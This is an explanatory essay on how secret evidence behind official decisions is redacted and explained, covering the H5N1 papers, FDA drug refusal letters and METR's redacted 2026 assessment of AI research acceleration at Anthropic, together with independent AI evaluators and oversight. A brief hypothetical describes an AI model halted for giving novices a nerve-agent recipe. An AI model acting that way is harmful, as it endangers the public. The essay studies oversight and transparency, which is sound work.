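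The board also said little about the new evidence. Its first statement after the vote said new evidence had made the research look more useful for surveillance but, as CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* put it, "did not elaborate". The longer findings added only that the evidence concerned how the virus was spreading and evolving in the field. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether the revised papers, the field data or the classified briefing had changed the members' minds.

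### The complaint that officials steered the vote

One of the six dissenters, Michael Osterholm of the University of Minnesota, wrote to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), through which the board reports to the government. In the leaked letter, he said the meeting "was designed to produce the outcome that occurred" and gave a one-sided picture of the risks and benefits, according to 660 CityNews' *No attempt to steer biosecurity boards decision on bird flu studies* (2012). He complained that no disinterested expert had told the board whether people with limited skills could repeat the experiments, and that an important group of senior flu experts was missing. He called the security briefing "incomplete" and "useless".

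Amy Patterson, the NIH official responsible, denied trying to steer the board towards a "right answer". According to a summary in CIDRAP News, which Osterholm's own research centre publishes, she said she had sent members the draft agenda on 21 March and found no comments from him, and that he had not suggested any experts to invite. She also said that the board was itself full of specialists and had discussed at length whether the papers would help an attacker.

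Most of this dispute is about emails and invitations, and an outsider who read the correspondence could settle that part. The votes also count against the strongest version of Osterholm's charge, since he joined the unanimous vote for Kawaoka's paper and a third of the board felt free to oppose Fouchier's. But the vote on Fouchier's paper would have been a tie if just three members had changed sides, so a more balanced agenda might have mattered.

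Patterson said she was not allowed to discuss the contents of the secret briefing, but that many members had told her they found it "thorough and helpful". People who had heard the briefing gave the public two opposite opinions of it, and the public had no way to judge which was right.

### How much of the reason survived

The board's explanation lost surprisingly little by omitting the methods. Readers still had the decision, the standard, the type of harm, the expected benefits, the board's reasons for giving one more weight than the other and, in March, the objections of the outvoted members. They could argue, without seeing a laboratory protocol, that the board had undervalued the warning to poorer countries or that a plan for secure sharing was unrealistic.

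Outsiders could not check the factual claim on which everything else depended, that the methods would help someone make a dangerous virus. In the March vote, eighteen people who had read the same manuscript split over this claim. Outsiders could see from the published findings exactly where the voters disagreed, but not who was right. Any trained virologist could judge that once the journals printed the papers. If the board had stuck to its first advice, outsiders would have had to take the claim on trust for as long as the restriction lasted. An explanation at this level is therefore weakest when the decision is to keep something secret.

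The same would be true of the AI model halted for giving out a nerve-agent recipe, because only people allowed to read the recipe can judge whether it would have worked.

A second review of the secret evidence helps outsiders, as the WHO panel's did in 2012. The panel's disagreement with the first group showed the public that informed people could reach either conclusion, though not who was right. It also gave the public a reason to ask who sat on each panel. Flu specialists understand the benefits of flu research better than most people do, and many depend on it for a living, which biases them in its favor. Security experts have the opposite bias. When the evidence must stay secret, the names and backgrounds of the people who read it are among the few things outsiders can use to judge the result.

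### A panel that kept its members secret

The next federal panel to review such research published even less. In 2014 the government stopped funding some experiments that could make flu and certain other viruses more dangerous. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a framework for reviewing such experiments. Under it, a funding agency such as NIH sent risky proposals to a panel of HHS officials, who assessed them against eight published criteria and gave nonbinding advice.

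In 2018 the panel "quietly approved" two bird flu projects, according to a Science report reproduced in KFF's *Controversial experiments that could make bird flu more risky poised to resume*. The projects belonged to the two laboratories that had set off the dispute in 2011.

| | Advisory board, March 2012 | Federal panel, 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Public | Secret |
| Test | Public | Public |
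| Decision | Announced when the meeting ended | Revealed by journalists in February 2019 |
| Votes | Public | Secret, if the panel held any |
| Reasons | The majority's and the dissenters' | A few sentences, published later |

HHS and NIH soon publicised the two projects but did not release the risk reviews, according to UW–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. *Research Reviews*, a web page from ASPR, the HHS agency that coordinated the panel, gives only a short account of them. It says that the panel asked for changes to reduce the risks, and that no feasible, equally effective method would have been safer. The second statement repeats one of the panel's eight criteria almost word for word, much as President Obama's order to Ralls repeated the statute.

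The public learned even less about refusals. The panel found parts of one project unacceptable in 2019 and parts of another in 2024. ASPR says information about the proposals is not public because NIH did not fund the work. This protects the applicants' ideas, but a private funder that receives a similar proposal cannot learn what worried the panel. The official accounts of the 2019 case also seem to conflict. ASPR says the panel found the risky part unacceptable as proposed, while *High-Risk Research* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO, says the panel found the proposal acceptable with extra safeguards. Both could be true if the panel meant that the scientists had to change the plan, but outsiders cannot check this without seeing the review.

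The public health scholars Inglesby and Lipsitch (2020) argued against this secrecy in *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation*. They asked the government to name the reviewers and publish its assessment of risks and benefits, including any dissenting views, before it funded an experiment. They accepted that reviews of ordinary grants stay private, because a bad choice there only wastes money that could have paid for better science, whereas a mistake in this research could start an epidemic among people who had no part in the decision. They were willing to leave out details that would help a scientist's competitors, as long as the reasons for the decision remained clear.

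Officials gave three main reasons for keeping the reviews private, and none of them was that the science was too dangerous to discuss.

Defenders of private review said reviewers needed to speak frankly. Francis Collins (2019), then the director of NIH, defended it as a way "to allow for candid critique" and said the process struck the right balance. But a panel can publish its conclusions without saying who argued what. NIH publishes the names of the scientists who review its ordinary grants, and the NSABB reported its dissenters' arguments in 2012 without naming the dissenters.

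They also wanted to protect the applicants' intellectual property. This is a good reason to keep an unfunded proposal private, since a rival could copy the idea. The reason is much weaker after an award, because NIH then publishes a description of the project.

The third reason was the reviewers' safety. HHS officials told GAO that staff had received threats because people thought they were involved in this kind of research. That is a serious reason to withhold names, but it does not justify withholding the reviewers' qualifications or the agencies they came from. GAO pointed out that officials had told it some of this information without harm. It also said that the secrecy had made it harder for GAO to judge whether the panel had the right expertise.

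### The rules since 2023

In the same month as GAO's report, the NSABB (2023) judged the panel more favorably than GAO had in its own draft recommendations. It thought the reviewers appeared to have the right expertise and that the process properly protected personal and commercial information. It still wanted more openness, including a published summary of the "key determinants" behind each funding decision, which is close to what the board itself had done in 2012. Members approved the draft with minor changes on 27 January, according to Dev's *NSABB Recommends New Biosecurity Oversight Framework*.

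In May 2024 the White House science office issued a new policy for research on dangerous pathogens, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity*. In May 2025 an executive order told the office to write stricter rules and to arrange for a halt in funding until the rules were ready. NIH suspended the funding in June. It also began requiring universities and other institutions to post the minutes of their local biosafety committees, and published the committees' membership lists.

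GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) found that, as of December 2025, HHS had not carried out the 2023 recommendations on openness. Its agencies were already reporting some risks and safeguards to other federal officials, but not to the public. Some officials told GAO they would support publishing general information. Others said they did not publish more because no rule required it.

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, dated 20 July 2026, replaces the 2024 policy and bans federal funding for research that makes pathogens more dangerous in specified ways. Proposals that might fall under the ban go to a single independent review body, which must "provide the names" of its members and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. The policy does not specify who receives this information, though the requirement appears under a heading that includes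 the word "transparency".

The body must also report publicly each year on its recommendations. It may leave out information that would compromise national security, the safety of research, business secrets, intellectual property or individuals' privacy. This list does not include the need for candour, which Collins had relied on.

Funding agencies had until October 2026 to set up the body. ASPR says that a government-funded research centre will run it and that details will follow. The halt in funding continues until the body exists and the agencies have issued their guidance.

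The new policy still requires less than the critics wanted. Inglesby and Lipsitch wanted the assessment published before an experiment began, but an annual report may appear months after the start. The report must also include the new body's recommendations, but not its reasons. For each project, the body could describe the harm it foresaw, how it weighed that harm, and any dissent, as the NSABB did in 2012, but a list of project titles marked "yes" or "no" would also comply.

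## Drug refusals the US regulator kept secret

The new US review body for pathogen research may leave business secrets, among other things, out of its public reports. For decades the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also cited business secrecy to avoid publicly discussing the drugs it refused to approve. It explained each refusal in detail to the company that made the drug and no one else, so patients and investors heard only what the company chose to tell them.

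The explanation comes in a complete response letter, which the FDA sends when it has reviewed an application and cannot approve the drug in its current form. The letter lists the deficiencies, such as an unconvincing trial, a safety problem or a fault in the factory, and may recommend how to fix them. The company can do more work and apply again. The company knows far more about the decision than Ralls knew about the order to sell its wind farms, because it has the agency's reasons in writing and in enough detail to act on.

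### Why the letters were confidential

The FDA treated letters about unapproved drugs as confidential commercial information. The Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold trade secrets and confidential business information obtained from others, and the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose such information without legal authority. The FDA's own regulations also generally stop it from revealing that an application exists, unless its existence is already public. According to an article on Mondaq, officials would not even confirm that they had sent an older kind of refusal letter, and the applicant had "complete control" over what became public.

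A letter contains the FDA's own conclusions as well as the company's secrets. For example, the FDA may conclude that a trial was too small, although officials can hardly state this without saying something about the trial.

In 2010 an FDA task force proposed publishing each letter when the agency issued it, arguing that much of the information in applications was neither a trade secret nor confidential commercial information. Companies replied that publishing the letters without their permission would be illegal (Gaffney, 2015, *FDA Researchers Make Case for More Transparency When Drugs are Rejected*), and the agency did not act on the proposal. Scott Gottlieb, who ran the FDA during President Trump's first term, also favoured publication but gave it up. He later wrote that the obstacle was "FDA resources", since staff would have had to black out the confidential passages in every letter,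 and never the industry's objections. Josh Morrison, who runs the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, quotes him in Life Science Leader's *An Incomplete Response*.

The FDA usually published a refusal letter if it later approved the drug, so the public could read about problems that companies had solved but not about those that kept drugs off the market.

### What companies left out

FDA staff, unlike outsiders, could tell how much the companies were omitting. Peter Lurie, then an associate commissioner, and five colleagues compared the secret letters with the companies' press releases in *Comparison of content of FDA letters not approving applications for new drugs* (2015), published in the medical journal BMJ. They included all 61 applications for which the FDA's drug centre first issued a complete response letter between 11 August 2008 and 27 June 2013. If an application received several letters,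 they used only the first (Rapaport, *Public Rarely Knows Why FDA Rejects New Drugs*, 2015). They searched for press releases on company websites, through search engines and in the Securities and Exchange Commission's database (Managed Healthcare Executive, *Pharma needs to be more upfront about FDA drug rejections*, 2015).

The researchers split every letter and press release into separate statements, which they sorted into seven broad subjects and 64 narrower ones. They counted a statement in a letter as matched if the press release covered the same issue. This test seems generous, because a company could pass it without conveying how serious the FDA thought the problem was.

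| Content of the letters | Number in the letters | Number matched in a press release |
|---|---|---|
| All statements | 687 | 93 (14%) |
| Statements about whether the drug works | 191 | 30 (16%) |
| Statements about safety | 150 | 22 (15%) |
| Letters calling for a new trial of safety or effectiveness | 32 | 19 (59%) |
| Letters reporting a higher death rate among treated patients | 7 | 1 (14%) |

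Companies issued no press release about 11 of the 61 refusals (18%), and for another 13 they issued one that matched nothing in the FDA's refusal letter. So in about two cases out of five, a person who relied on press releases would have learned none of the FDA's reasons. Clinical Informatics News' *The Confidential Reasons Drugs Are Rejected by the FDA* (2015) reports that the letters contained about eleven statements each on average, but the median press release matched just one. The omitted reasons were not mostly technicalities, since 87% of the letters raised a concern about safety or effectiveness.

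The count gives every statement equal weight, so leaving out a minor point about the label counts as much against a company as leaving out deaths. In *Chipping Away at FOIA Exemptions* (Karst and Torrente, 2015), two lawyers sympathetic to the industry objected that the study does not show how many of the reasons were important to investors, or how many of the companies had to report to the Securities and Exchange Commission. They also considered the study advocacy by an agency that wanted to publish the letters. Because the letters stayed secret, nobody outside the FDA could check how its staff had matched the statements.

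These are good reasons not to rely on the 14% figure. They do less to weaken the finding about deaths, which is not a minor point, although seven letters are too few to support a general rate.

A later FDA study found even less disclosure at an earlier stage. *Contents of US Food and Drug Administration Refuse-to-File Letters* (Chahal, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2021) examined 103 letters in which the agency had refused to begin a full review. Applicants disclosed only 16 of the letters and 35 of the 644 reasons in them.

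### How a company softens a refusal

Lurie told Managed Healthcare Executive that the statements in the companies' press releases were typically accurate but incomplete, and that only a minority made clear that the company could not start selling the drug. When an official stays silent about a decision, whoever received it controls the public account and can soften that account by choosing which true facts to mention.

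What companies chose to disclose in Lurie's sample fits this explanation. They disclosed the demand for a new trial far more often than anything else, perhaps because it lets them say they have a clear path forward, as Clinical Informatics News suggested. A new trial is also hard to hide for long. Even so, 13 of the 32 companies that faced such a demand did not disclose it.

When applicants called the FDA's decisions overcautious or arbitrary, the agency could not correct the record without breaking its own rules. Karst and Torrente suspected that its interest in publication came partly from frustration at having to keep quiet. If so, officials also wanted to protect their own reputation, but the public would still have been better off hearing from both sides.

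The same thing could easily happen with AI. For days in June 2026, Anthropic was the main public source on its own shutdown. Suppose the reviewer who halted the nerve-agent model says nothing, on the grounds that the test results are the company's confidential information. The company could announce that it had taken the model offline to strengthen its filters. That would be true, but customers would not suspect that the model had given novices a recipe for a chemical weapon.

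Securities law punishes misleading half-truths as well as lies, which limits what a listed company can say about a refusal. Silence is much safer legally. Form 8-K has no item specifically for refused drugs, so the company's lawyers often have to judge whether a refusal matters enough to announce. Rapaport reports that the listed companies in Lurie's sample were more likely than unlisted ones to issue a press release, and that their releases tended to match more of the FDA's points. This suggests the law has some effect, though listed companies may also have more practice at issuing press releases.

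The accuracy of the companies' statements therefore depended partly on a law designed to protect investors. That law does little for a patient deciding whether to join another trial of the same drug, who would want to know about the deaths even if they didn't affect the share price. A regulator that stays silent about a privately held AI company can rely on this law even less, because the company has no public shareholders to mislead.

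### Publication since July 2025

On 10 July 2025 the FDA published more than 200 refusal letters from 2020 to 2024. Marty Makary, then its commissioner, said that drug developers had been "playing a guessing game". The FDA also said in the announcement that companies "often misrepresent" its reasons, citing the 2015 study. That claim goes further than the study, which found many omissions but did not report that companies routinely made false statements.

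The first release changed little. All the letters concerned drugs that the FDA had since approved, and most were already on its website (Wicks and Butler, 2025, *Radical Transparency or Radical Redundancy?*). The main change came on 4 September, when the FDA released 89 unpublished letters about pending or withdrawn applications and promised to publish future letters promptly after sending them. According to Wicks and Butler (2025, *Radical Transparency, Act II*), the public had never had access to letters of this kind.

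The FDA removed trade secrets and confidential commercial information before publishing the letters. *FDA’s Real-Time Release of Complete Response Letters (“CRLs”)* (2026), a guide for companies by the law firm Debevoise, reports that officials often blacked out much of the material on manufacturing and product quality but less of the material on clinical and statistical problems, and that they left in the names of the company and the drug. A reader could usually learn why the FDA doubted a trial without learning how to make the product.

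Some companies began to say more. In February 2026 Disc, a biotech company, published its refusal letter when it announced that the FDA had rejected its drug for a rare disease. Its chief executive, John Quisel, called the openness "a new standard", according to BioSpace's *FDA’s CRL transparency policy is boosting biopharma accountability*. Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reported that Ritu Baral, an analyst at the investment bank TD Cowen, called investors' response "unanimously positive". This evidence is still only anecdotal, but researchers could now repeat Lurie's comparison with letters that anyone can read. That would show whether companies have become more candid and let outsiders check the matching.

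### The industry's objections

The FDA refused Capricor Therapeutics' treatment for a muscle-wasting disease. The company complained that the agency had published the refusal letter without warning and had misinterpreted the company's data. On 20 April 2026, a law firm filed a petition with the FDA on behalf of an anonymous drug company. *CRL Release Update* (Dickos and Butler, 2026) describes the petition's arguments in detail.

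The petition's main legal claim is that publishing the letters violates the Freedom of Information Act, the Trade Secrets Act and the FDA's own regulations. It also claims that the agency reversed decades of practice without acknowledging the change or adequately explaining it. Lurie and his colleagues themselves wrote in 2015 that publishing the letters would probably require new regulations. In April 2026, Makary asked Congress for explicit authority to release the information in the letters, which suggests that he saw some legal risk.

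The law firm counted 127 letters about unapproved applications in the FDA's database, and found that at least 36 revealed an application that nobody had publicly disclosed. It presented these disclosures as a breach of the rules, which they may well be. But the count also suggests that many companies were still keeping their refusals entirely secret. The firm also complained that in almost half the letters the FDA "did not redact substantive deficiency information". That information is largely the FDA's reasons, so the public would learn little more from a letter without it than that the agency had refused the drug.

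The petition's economic argument is about free riding. A company may spend years and a lot of money learning what the FDA will not accept, and a rival can then learn the same thing for free by reading the letter. The FDA had promised that publication would help developers "avoid blind alleys", which the petition presents as an admission that it helps competitors. This is a fair concern, because companies may hesitate to go first if others can learn from their failures. But if the letter stays secret, a rival may repeat the failed approach and enroll patients in a trial that the FDA could have predicted it would find inadequate. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

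The petition adds that a published refusal could scare off investors and end work on a drug that could still succeed. This worry is reasonable, since the drugs refused in the first 200 letters all later won approval. For the same reason, a published letter should explain what the company could still do to win approval.

Defenders of secrecy also argue that it protects candour. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, argued in June 2026 that publication hinders discussion between the FDA and companies, according to RAPS's *Expert*. Reviewers who expect journalists to read a letter may write it more guardedly, and companies may share their doubts less freely. But reviewers already knew that the FDA would probably publish a letter if it later approved the drug, so their position changed less than it seems.

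### A policy that keeps stopping

The FDA stopped publishing new letters after the petition arrived, but did not announce the pause. It became public only in July, when a government spokesperson confirmed it for Fierce Biotech's *FDA halts release new drug rejection letters while working formalize policy*. Makary had left in May. Days after the confirmation, the agency posted 14 more letters, and the spokesperson then promised further "appropriately redacted" ones, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA plans release more drug rejection letters controversial policy resumes*.

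Officials planned to propose a rule in October to "clarify and expand" the commissioner's discretion to publish, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. On 2 October the FDA defended publication again in *Transparency Makes Modern Regulatory Science Stronger* (2026), arguing that selective disclosure by companies could mislead patients and investors. By 12 November it appeared to have paused the releases again, Liu reported in *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (2026).

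A company that receives a refusal therefore cannot be sure whether the public will see it. That uncertainty may keep some companies honest in their press releases, but a fixed rule would do so far more reliably. A commissioner who can choose which letters to publish could also embarrass one company and spare another.

The petition's most practical request would still let the FDA publish its letters. It asks the agency to warn a company before posting its letter and allow ten days for objections, much as the agency already does when someone requests records under the Freedom of Information Act. Dickos and Butler doubt that this would save officials any work, but think it might produce more accurate redactions. It would also give a company time to ask a court to block the release, though a company that wanted to hide its application would find that hard to do in a public lawsuit. No company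 had sued by late April. The FDA could use the same ten days to collect a short reply from the company and post it beside the letter, so that readers would see a complaint like Capricor's next to the reasons the company disputes.

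## Published verdicts on AI companies with redacted evidence

When the FDA publishes a refusal letter, its own staff decide what to redact. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had less control over redactions when it published its findings on Anthropic in November 2026. METR reached its own conclusions, but Anthropic could remove any non-public evidence for them, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

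METR was studying how much AI speeds up AI development. If a company's models help build their successors, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, and outsiders will have less time to check it. AI companies own most of the data that could show whether this is happening.

### What METR saw and concluded

METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed data on test scores, computing power, staffing and the use of AI. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic could decline individual requests but gave more access than METR had expected. METR saw scores for unreleased models but neither asked for nor received a chance to try them.

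METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* on 5 November 2026. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. The estimate applied to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade.

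The main evidence METR could publish was an index that combines scores from many tests. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other ways of analysing the same data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

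METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025. One researcher at Anthropic told METR that hiring was probably the biggest of these factors.

### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had kept the right to tell readers whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material. It did so at the top of the report, and included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Bot Mutiny lists the missing items as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

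The table does roughly what the Vaughn index did for the White House framework, though METR warned that some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the redacted content. Without the table, readers might have thought METR based its conclusion almost entirely on the benchmark index.

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a rival that learned which bottlenecks Anthropic had overcome, and how, could save months of work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to slow down, and anyone who shares that view will see faster rivals as a danger to the public. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial lead, so outsiders cannot tell which motive lay behind any particular redaction. Brinsa notes that METR recorded the company's reasoning without endorsing it.

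The reasoning is less convincing when the reader is a legislature. On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons' business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. Pip White, who runs the company's British and Irish business, replied a week later in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (White, 2026), refusing to give the committee either the full report or the omitted information. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

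Members of Parliament do not build AI models, so the evidence could speed up a rival only if one of them leaked it. Anthropic could have reduced that risk by letting two or three members read the report in a locked room, or by writing them a gist. White offered neither in the letter. In June, Anthropic had itself complained that the Commerce Department's letter gave no details.

A legislature can also compel disclosure. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) endorsed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic. He would have preferred fewer redactions but was willing to accept them if the alternative was no report.

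### Two versions of the August risk report

A second document METR published the same day shows what a reader with private access can catch. Anthropic publishes regular reports on the risks of its own models. In August 2026 it said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. METR had also read the private version. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in that version was a speedup of just below a factor of two, which the company thought more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible".

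METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one early indicator in the private report. METR thought Anthropic would have informed readers better by describing the result as about two. The public sentence was not false, since it matched Anthropic's best estimate, but it left out how close that estimate was to two and how unsure the company was. Peter Lurie and his colleagues found the same kind of omission in drug companies' press releases.

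The omission mattered because Anthropic's safety policy sets thresholds for how much AI may speed up its research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not describing her own research, went further. She wrote that, from her reading of the main report and the policy, Anthropic seemed to have crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

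On 10 November, Anthropic said that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The announcement was in an amended S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public in the United States. The policy applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it, and Anthropic said it was relying on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not say that its current models had already caused the acceleration, so it reached the result METR's work pointed towards without conceding METR's point about July. Readers cannot easily check this reason either, because the material Anthropic had removed from METR's report included details of forecasts.

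### What readers can infer from the redacted report

Readers can check METR's conclusion about the speed-up more fully than its other conclusions. Every published analysis of the index shows some acceleration, though the lowest figure, 1.1, is barely any. The public evidence therefore makes a doubling believable but doesn't establish it.

The index cannot show why progress sped up. Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the acceleration came from AI. In informal polls, they said the best internal model made them about twelve times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence, because an engineer who writes code in minutes may still wait days for a training run. The 80% figure is therefore mostly METR's judgement, based partly on evidence that readers cannot see.

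Readers have the least evidence for the report's claims about the future. According to Mowshowitz, METR observed no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop the acceleration from growing. This may be the report's most important finding, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks.

Readers still have some reasons to trust METR. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the evidence seems to have changed their minds. METR had also criticised Anthropic before, judging in May that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because Anthropic had read too much into a small staff survey (METR, 2026).

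White's statement that Anthropic broadly agrees with the findings is weaker support than it looks. A company about to sell shares has good reason to let investors hear that its products are improving twice as fast as before. Her concession that others will struggle to verify the work is more persuasive, because Anthropic gains nothing from it.

Readers who completely trust METR's honesty could still doubt its conclusion. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers on both sides were very uncertain about it. The team was not unanimous, much as the NSABB's members split over the bird flu paper. A second group with the same access might therefore reach a different figure. Hiring one would take some of Anthropic's staff time and add some risk of a leak, but the public would learn how much the conclusion depended on who had read the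 evidence.

### Who pays METR, and who controls what it publishes

METR took no money from Anthropic for the assessment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. METR's funding comes from elsewhere, and its *Updates* record about $71 million in new commitments in the six months to August 2026. Anthropic therefore cannot punish a harsh report by withholding a fee, but it can refuse METR access next time. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the member's work.

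METR has reported that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that these ties disqualify METR. If METR's staff who deal with Anthropic had to be as independent as financial auditors, Gyges thinks the whole organisation would probably have to step aside. He also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

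METR publicly faulted two of Anthropic's risk reports in 2026, which is evidence against the suggestion that it goes easy on the company. The complaint about authority is much harder to answer, because midway through the autumn assessment Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so it could only tell readers that the check had not happened. Cancelling an inquiry hides more than redacting its results, because it leaves the reviewer with no results to describe in a table.

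The terms on which METR published varied during the year:

- In March, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), the company shared an unredacted version of the report. METR could then judge whether each of the five redactions in the public version was justified.
- For the February risk report, Anthropic did not ask for comments on any specific redactions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) explains that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence, but that METR did not examine whether Anthropic should have left it out.
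- For a study of four companies, published in May, each company approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), the reviewers said that, except where they noted it, no further redacted information was important to their conclusions.
- In September METR (2026) drafted a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version.

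The treatment of the February report shows that a company can avoid any rule about redactions by leaving the sensitive evidence out of its report, since it then has no redactions to justify. The March arrangement protected readers better because someone outside the company assessed whether the secrecy was necessary.

### What the embedded evaluators may publish

In September 2026 Amodei promised to give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. They would verify that Anthropic follows its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI.

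Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started and would publish the results of its risk assessments. The company said it could not share everything publicly because some information would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It would therefore give evaluators deep access and let them report evidence and "reasoned conclusions". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic could still require METR to redact some sensitive findings.

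If METR keeps the terms it had in the autumn, the evaluators will be free to publish their main conclusions and to say whether Anthropic removed anything and whether the removals mattered, but not to publish the evidence. They are rather like special advocates, who see closed material on behalf of people who cannot, except that no judge rules on what the evaluators may pass on.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

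Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that governments place inside banks. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, reply that bank supervisors have three things the evaluators lack: funding that the bank cannot cut off, fixed steps for escalating a concern, and the power to stop something. They propose that the companies pay into a common fund run by an independent body, and that each company publish a summary of every major decision, with a stated reason and a time limit for anything it leaves out.

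American bank examiners keep their reports confidential, and the public tolerates this partly because examiners can order a bank to change. An evaluator that cannot order an AI company to change has to rely on what other people do after reading its report, so redactions weaken its influence more than they would weaken a bank supervisor's.

### What the law says about redactions

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and to report on their new models. They may redact these documents, but must describe the character of what they removed and justify it, as far as they can without giving away the secret. They must also keep the unredacted information for five years. New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's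 AI Act, deal with the problem differently:

| | What a company may remove | What it must tell the public about removals | Who else can see the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | What it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey other laws | Their character and the justification | Nobody automatically |
| RAISE Act, as legislators passed it in June 2025 | What it must to protect public safety, trade secrets or privacy, or to obey other laws | Nothing specific | The attorney general and state security officials, on request |
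| EU code | Details that would weaken safety measures, and sensitive commercial information | Nothing specific | The EU's AI Office, unless national security law forbids it |

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The original version is still useful as a model because it would have let officials compare the public text with the private one.

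The Californian and EU approaches to redaction would work well together. Under California's SB 53, the public learns what kind of information a company removed, such as a trade secret, but has to trust the company's description. The attorney general can enforce the law in court, and because companies must keep the original, there should be a full version to examine. The EU code gives a regulator the whole document, but readers of the public summary may not know that anything is missing.

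None of these rules governed METR's assessment, because they cover documents that companies produce to meet their own obligations. SB 53 does require large developers to send California's emergency services office regular summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The law exempts these summaries from public records requests, so state officials may learn about some of the risks METR studied, but the public will not hear about them from the state.

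### Proving that a secret text has not changed

Keeping the original only helps if nobody has altered it. Cryptographers have a simple way to check this, called a commitment. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string of characters. The same text always produces the same string, and even a tiny change produces a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that produce the same string.

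Suppose a reviewer has secretly rated a company's acceleration as 2 on a scale from 1 to 3. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, turns each possible rating into 64 characters, which begin as follows:

| Text | Start of its hash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273 |
| 2 | d4735e3a |
| 3 | 4e074085 |

In June the reviewer publishes the full string that begins d4735e3a. In December she reveals that her rating was 2, and anyone can run the function on "2" and get the same string. If she claimed it was 3, they would get the string beginning 4e074085 and know she had changed her answer.

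This example is insecure because a rival could hash all three ratings in June and see which one matched. The reviewer can prevent this by adding a long random string to her text before hashing it, then revealing both in December.

In April 2026, Anthropic used cryptographic commitments in its technical account of the Mythos model's hacking skills. Most of the software flaws Mythos had found had not yet been fixed, and describing them would have helped attackers, so the company published hashes of documents about some of them and promised to release the documents later. Once it does, readers can confirm that Anthropic had those documents in April, and programmers can test whether the flaws are real.

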